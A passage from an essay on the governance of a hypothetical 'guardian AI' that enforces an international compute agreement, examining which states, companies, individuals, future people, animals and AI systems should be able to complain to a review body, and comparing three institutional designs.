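The neighbouring state has a stronger legal argument than the host state but a worse choice of forums. The host state accepted remote deactivation when it joined. A treaty does not bind a country that has not agreed to it, so the neighbour can argue that the coalition had no right to interfere with computers on its territory. Scher and colleagues justify acting against outsiders by the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that right depends on an armed attack, and a hospital analysing scans does not easily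 fit that term. The neighbour would still struggle to find a forum, because neither the United States nor China has a general declaration in force accepting the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction, and both can veto action by the Security Council.

The owner's chances depend heavily on how the system switched off the chips. If it had ordered the host state's police to cut the power, the company could have complained against that state, as Youssef Nada did against Switzerland. The presumption that helped Ireland in the *Bosphorus* case would probably not apply, because the coalition has no court of its own. A remote signal involves no police officer and no national decision, so the judges in Strasbourg might conclude, as they did about the international force in Kosovo, that the act was not attributable to the respondent state.

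The owner could still argue that the host state had let the system into the country without securing any remedy for its mistakes, but claimants at the European Court of Human Rights have rarely won on that basis. Automating the last step of enforcement could therefore deprive people of the respondent they are most likely to be able to sue.

Foreign shareholders may have more recourse than the company or its customers. Like the owner of the Sri Lankan shrimp farm, they could accuse the host state of failing to take precautions, such as insisting on a warning or a backup before accepting remote shutdowns. A tribunal might reject the argument, particularly if the treaty has an exception for security measures, but it would hear the case. Patients whose operations the hospital postponed could not bring that claim.

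Local shareholders have no forum of their own, because investment treaties do not cover them. They depend on the company to sue, win and pass on the money.

The refugee has none either if the system imposed the ban without involving a national agency. The host state could take up the case, but only if it chose to and accepted the International Law Commission's proposal on protecting refugees. Under Article IX of the agreement, American and Chinese officials may interview people who have worked on restricted topics, and the researcher's home state may oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This safeguard might put a refugee in danger, because the overseer could be an official from the government they fled.

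The government of an unrecognised territory would probably be unable to use either Article XI or the International Court of Justice, which could matter a great deal for Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, much as it already does for nuclear safeguards. It would then have a member's duties without an express right to raise a concern. Few places would have more inspectors, because a Taiwanese company, TSMC, has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips.

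The people who lost their water have no claim against the enforcer because under Article XII a Party "may" act but does not have to. Their own state might have been liable if it had known of a real and immediate threat and done nothing, but it had no warning. If the country that hosted the secret project is a Party, another government could complain about it under Article XI, but the Council could not award the victims money. Even if the agreement had required the coalition to intervene, the victims would probably have faced the immunity that stopped the Srebrenica families from suing the UN.

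## Whose claims a review body for a guardian AI should hear

In the invented data-centre case, the host state could at least raise a concern under the draft agreement, but the neighbouring state, the hospital and the people who lost their water could do nothing. Whether that is a defect depends on why anyone should be entitled to complain. Political philosophers have offered several answers, mostly while discussing who should vote or take part in a decision. A right to complain is more limited than a right to vote, because a complaint concerns a single act and someone else decides it. This difference affects how well their arguments apply to complaints.

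### Those who agreed to the enforcer

The traditional answer rests on state consent. States create an international body by treaty, and the treaty binds only those that join. Members accept the body's power partly in return for a right to complain about it, so a state that stayed out has no such right. On this view, the draft agreement is correct to admit complaints only from its Parties.

*Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) contrasts two models of accountability. Under the delegation model, power is legitimate only if someone authorised it for a purpose, so whoever holds it should answer to those who granted it. The World Bank answers in this way to the governments that fund it, and senior officials who seriously antagonised the United States have had to resign. Under the participation model, the Bank should answer to the people its decisions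 affect, including the poor. Grant and Keohane think the Bank and its critics often talk past each other because each side assumes a different model.

When people delegate power to an enforcer, it is clear whom the enforcer must answer to, and those people can usually withdraw its money or powers. But a guardian AI would also act on people who never delegated power to it. If two countries agree to let a machine switch off computers in a third, their agreement may be a reason to reject their own complaints, but it is no reason to reject the third country's.

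The list of eligible complainants could also be very short. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven states, the members of the G7, were party to all seven of the most important international AI initiatives. About a hundred states were party to none. If a guardian AI had a similar membership, most of the world's governments would be subject to its decisions with no right to challenge them.

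### Those whom it coerces

In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, Abizadeh (2008) starts from the democratic principle that a state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces. Coercion subjects one person to another's will, even if it leaves them many good options. Border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, with means such as police dogs, electric wires and deportation. Abizadeh concludes that a democratic state must justify its border controls to foreigners too.

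Critics of this conclusion say that democracy needs a people with definite limits. Abizadeh replies that no people can settle its own limits democratically, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote on the question.

Abizadeh's argument applies easily to a guardian AI, because he counts both direct physical prevention and the threat of a penalty as coercion. Disabling a chip and threatening to punish unauthorised training would both qualify, so the owner of the data centre, the refugee researcher and the neighbouring state could all complain. Abizadeh would want more than a right to complain, since he calls for institutions in which foreigners help make the policy.

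The political theorist David Miller replied in 2010 that border controls usually prevent people from doing only one thing, which needs less justification than coercion. A guardian AI's operators could say the same, because the system would stop people only from building dangerous AI. That defence is reasonable if the system makes no mistakes. But the owner of the data centre lost 19 days of lawful work, and nobody could establish that without hearing the owner's complaint.

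*Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders* raises a different objection, that coercion needs democratic approval only from people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. A traveller turned away by one country can often try another, so the objection weakens Abizadeh's case about borders. But it strengthens the case for hearing complaints about a guardian AI, because nobody could move out of its reach.

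Coercion is a narrower test than harm. When the system shut down the hospital's computing, it coerced the owner of the chips. It also harmed the patients whose operations the hospital postponed, but it did not order them to do anything or stop them from doing anything.

### Those whose interests it affects

The patients would qualify under the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. The principle seems circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who the voters are. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin avoids this problem by including everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.

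Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts that this would mean a single worldwide electorate voting on everything. He thinks including too many people would do no harm, since those with nothing at stake would vote at random and make no difference to the result. His later chapter *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) argues that giving a vote to everyone subject to a law would also extend the electorate far beyond national borders, because states now apply some of their laws, such as those on terrorism, to foreigners abroad.

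Grant and Keohane object that the all-affected principle would entitle anyone who buys petrol to join the deliberations of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) proposes including only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. A guardian AI would have enormous capacity, so only the limits of its legal mandate would keep this group small.

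The principle is easier to apply to complaints. An electorate has to exist before a decision, but a complaint comes afterwards, when the review body can find out who lost what. This avoids the circularity and the need to include everyone who might have been affected. But including too many people does do harm here, because each unfounded complaint takes time to reject.

*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if the right to take part rests on people's interests, it is not obvious that everyone's right should be equal. Many supporters of democracy would be uncomfortable with unequal rights in an election, but such rights suit a review body well. It could give a full hearing to a patient who missed an operation and none to someone who paid slightly more for a laptop because of chip controls.

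### Protection from domination

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason for complaint that does not depend on harm. On his account, a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that power goes unused. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit (2016) gives the example of a benevolent despot whose subjects live well but depend on the despot's goodwill. He also argues that an international agency should not dominate a people. A guardian AI that treated everyone well would still dominate them if nobody could challenge it.

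Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, compares citizens to the authors and editors of a newspaper. Elections let them write policy together, and the right to contest decisions lets each of them edit it. An editor influences even articles that need no changes, because writers try to avoid rejection. Officials may likewise take more care if they expect an appeal. A machine would do so only if its operators used the rulings on appeals to correct it.

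Pettit argues that contestation mainly guards against a government doing what it should not, while elections guard against its failing to do what it should. The people who lost their water complain of a failure to act, which would normally be a matter for elections, but nobody would elect a guardian AI.

Ferejohn (2006), in *Accountability and Contracting Out by Global Administrative Bodies*, argues that global institutions have to rely on legal accountability even where political accountability might be more attractive. A third party with no stake in the outcome, such as a judge, should then decide. Judges can establish whether the system broke its rules, but they are less well placed to say whether it should have had different rules.

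*The Domination of States* (2016) attributes to Pettit the view that only states that represent their people can claim protection from domination, and challenges it. A review body would do better to hear complaints from every government. People living under a dictatorship also need working hospitals, and a body that excluded undemocratic governments would have to judge how democratic each government was before it could look at a mistaken shutdown.

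The principles give different answers for three of the claimants in the data-centre case.

| Basis for complaint | Neighbouring state that did not join | Patient whose operation was postponed | Resident harmed because the system did not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent or delegation | No | Only through a member government | Only through a member government |
| Coercion | Yes | Probably not | Only if the system had stopped people from protecting themselves |
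| Affected interests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection from domination | Yes, though Pettit would require it to represent its people | Yes | Weak, because the remedy is mainly political |

A person or state that the enforcer coerced has the clearest claim, because the enforcer chose to act against them and can be expected to explain why. Serious harm to bystanders is also a good reason for a hearing, within limits. The resident's claim, which is about inaction, is the hardest to classify. If the city had wanted to defend its waterworks with its own AI and the guardian AI had forbidden it, the guardian AI would have taken away the residents' means of protecting themselves. A prison does much the same to its inmates, and it has to protect them from one another. The resident's complaint would therefore be much stronger than if the guardian AI had merely failed to help.

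### The practical case against open access

The usual objection to admitting everyone is the number of complaints. The European Court of Human Rights received 0.43 applications for every 10,000 inhabitants in 2025. With a world population of about 8.3 billion, the same rate would produce:

8,300,000,000 ÷ 10,000 × 0.43 ≈ 357,000 complaints a year

That is about eleven times the European court's intake. The court has 46 judges, so a review body with the same number of complaints per judge would need more than 500. If the same share of complaints were inadmissible, the body would reject about 264,000 without considering their merits.

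The estimate is rough. The figure may be lower for a guardian AI, because it would have one task, while the European court hears complaints about prisons, trials, property and much else. Europeans also have more lawyers and know their court better than most people would know a new body. But a system that watched everyone could give everyone something to complain about, and chatbots make complaints easy to write, so the figure could also be higher. Complaints would arrive unevenly, because one mistaken shutdown could affect millions of people in a day.

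Existing bodies have received very different numbers of claims. The UN's Ombudsperson accepted 111 petitions in about fourteen years, while the compensation commission for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait received more than 2.6 million claims. The commission handled these by grouping similar claims and paying fixed sums to people who had fled. A review body could do the same after a large shutdown, because it would have to decide only once whether the system had made a mistake.

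Delay is a more serious worry, since a few days might be enough to finish training a dangerous AI. But a complaint need not stop enforcement while the judges consider it. They could leave the chips off, ask for an explanation within days and award compensation later. Quick relief would still matter for a hospital, so the judges would need the power to order a partial restart under supervision.

Open access would also benefit companies that can afford to complain often. Chesterman notes that a small number of private companies make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, such as what to build and when to release it. These companies would be frequent targets of a guardian AI, and they could challenge every restriction in the hope of wearing the enforcer down. Companies should still be able to complain, because many hospitals and data centres are companies. The review body could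 charge large firms the full cost of their cases and hear the complaints that allege the most harm first, regardless of when they were filed.

Governments might refuse to join if judges could review their decisions. Five African states withdrew individuals' right to take them to the African Court after judgments they disliked, and the United States and China are unlikely to be more accommodating. But those two would need other countries' help to run a guardian AI. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Netherlands and other countries with something the founders need could demand a review body in return for their cooperation. Countries without such leverage have the most reason to want the right to complain written into the founding treaty.

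### Ways to narrow or widen access

A review body could require claimants to try other remedies first, as human rights courts do. If the system's operators had to answer complaints within a week, they could correct simple errors, such as mistaking medical scans for illegal training. But the rule would exclude people who could not wait and those who gave up after a first refusal. Requiring claimants to go to national courts as well would be pointless where the system had switched off chips by remote signal, because no national court could switch them back on.

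Requiring a minimum level of harm would keep out trivial complaints. It would also exclude people with small individual losses, even if a shutdown affected a million households and their combined losses were very large.

The judges could also require leave to file, meaning a claimant must first persuade one of them that the case is arguable. England's courts use this filter when people challenge government decisions. It is quick and flexible, but it disadvantages people without lawyers and people with unusual cases, and every case against a guardian AI would be unusual in the early years.

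Group claims would help the million households, because one case could settle the issue for all of them. An association could also complain for people who would not qualify individually, as in the European court's climate judgment. People no association wanted to represent would still have no way to complain. Those who did have a representative might disagree with it, as some Rohingya may with The Gambia. The judges could reduce that problem by letting members leave the group and by requiring court approval for any settlement.

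A public advocate could file for people who have no organisation to represent them or who are afraid to complain. Spain's Defensor del Pueblo, for example, can challenge laws in the Constitutional Court and bring cases there over violations of an individual's rights. An advocate at the review body could notice a pattern of errors that no single victim could see, but would have to turn many people away for lack of time. Those people should keep the right to apply for leave themselves. The founding states should not be the only ones to choose the advocate, who might then decline the cases that would embarrass them most.

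Some complaints would not arise if people could ask in advance what the system allowed. Pettit points out that editors save themselves work by publishing guidelines and inviting writers to check with them. The draft agreement already lets researchers ask whether a project is permitted. If the answer bound the system, a hospital that had obtained approval would be protected, and it would have a simple case if the system ignored that approval.

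### Claimants who cannot speak for themselves

A guardian AI might last for centuries, so its decisions could greatly affect people who do not yet exist. Goodin points out that these people cannot vote but could have guardians, as young heirs do. Courts have occasionally allowed similar representation. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines let a group of children sue on behalf of themselves and generations not yet born to challenge logging licences.

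Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation* that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, so the all-affected principle does not require us to include them. A well-known argument for this is that major policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so someone alive in 2200 could hardly complain about a policy without which they would not exist.

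That argument is weaker against a guardian AI than against an old law or a depleted mine. The system would still be running in 2200 and could interfere directly with the people alive then, who could complain for themselves if the review body still existed and could reopen old rulings. Bans that expired unless renewed would also help. A guardian for future people would be most useful when the system was about to do something irreversible.

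In *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed that a river or forest should have legal rights and a human guardian to sue on its behalf, and that any compensation should go towards restoring it. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gives nature rights that anyone may ask the authorities to enforce. The country's Constitutional Court relied on those rights in 2021 to stop mining in the Los Cedros forest.

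New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and gave it two guardians, one nominated by the government and the other by Māori tribes with interests in the river. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) observes that the legal person in such cases is really an organisation of people with duties towards the river. This supports the main objection to Stone, that nobody can ask a river what it wants and the guardians may present their own preferences as the river's. The objection matters less when the harm is obvious. If an attack on a data centre polluted a river, a guardian could ask for a clean-up without claiming to know what the river wants.

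Unlike rivers, many animals can suffer, but courts have been reluctant to treat them as claimants. In 2022 New York's highest court refused, by five votes to two, to consider releasing an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo. A public advocate could bring complaints about serious harm to animals without a ruling that animals are legal persons.

A guardian AI might also shut down or delete other AI systems. According to Alexander and colleagues, the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has dealt with the question. They distinguish legal persons that the law creates for convenience, such as companies, from human beings, whom it recognises as persons because of what they are. They expect that treating some advanced AI systems as objects will eventually make the law incoherent, for example if people want to marry them or leave them money.

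Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, argues for giving AI systems limited legal personhood, without claiming that they are conscious. Each system would act through a company with a restricted purpose, inside a holding company that people control. If the review body accepted complaints from companies, an AI system could complain through its own. Brensing also reports legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's objection that such entities would help people evade responsibility and would undermine democratic control. A developer who lost a case could have the AI's company bring it again, or make a thousand copies of the system and file a complaint for each.

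LoPucki's point about responsibility applies strongly to a company that wants to blame its software for an injury. It applies less to a human advocate who asks whether the guardian AI needs to delete a system that might be able to suffer, because people remain responsible for raising the question and answering it.

If AI systems do have interests, deletion could be a grave and permanent wrong, and a rule against hearing any complaint about it would make the mistake impossible to correct. But letting AI systems complain directly would give them a way to obstruct the guardian AI that is supposed to restrain them. A cautious compromise would be to let the public advocate ask the operators to store a deleted system securely, so that it could run again if people later concluded that the deletion was wrong. However, somebody might steal the stored system.

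### Three workable designs

Any review body would need operators who could change what the guardian AI does. If nobody could override the system, the judges could only order the states behind it to pay compensation.

**A court for those the system coerces** would let any state, company or individual it had restricted file directly, whether or not their country had joined. The judges could order the operators to lift a restriction and the member states to pay for the damage. The caseload would depend mainly on how often the system intervened, so a small court might be enough. However, patients and other bystanders would have to rely on their governments, and people harmed by the system's failure to act would usually get nothing. Large AI companies would probably be among the most frequent claimants.

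**A court with a public advocate.** People the system had coerced would have the same direct access, and bystanders who had suffered serious harm could join a group claim or ask the court for permission to bring their own. The advocate could file for people unable to do so and bring complaints about harm to future people, animals, nature or AI systems. People harmed by the system's failure to act could claim if it had prevented them from protecting themselves or if its operators had ignored a specific warning. The judges could award them money but could not order the system to intervene, because such orders would gradually extend its power.

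This design leaves the fewest people without a hearing, but it costs the most and would take longer to reach decisions. A levy on the monitored chips could fund it, which would avoid the cash shortages that have hampered the UN's Ombudsperson. The founding states would pay compensation to strangers, so they would have more reason to reject this design than either of the others.

**An open complaints office** would let anyone complain to an ombudsperson, who would choose which cases to investigate and recommend a correction. As with the UN's al-Qaeda list, the recommendation would take effect unless every member of the governing council rejected it. On a council made up of the United States and China, neither country alone could block the correction of its own mistakes. The founders might accept this more readily than a court, and the office could open quickly. But it could not award compensation,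 and it would depend on the operators for information. It would also fail a claimant whom both governments preferred to ignore, such as a small country whose data centre they were glad to see closed.
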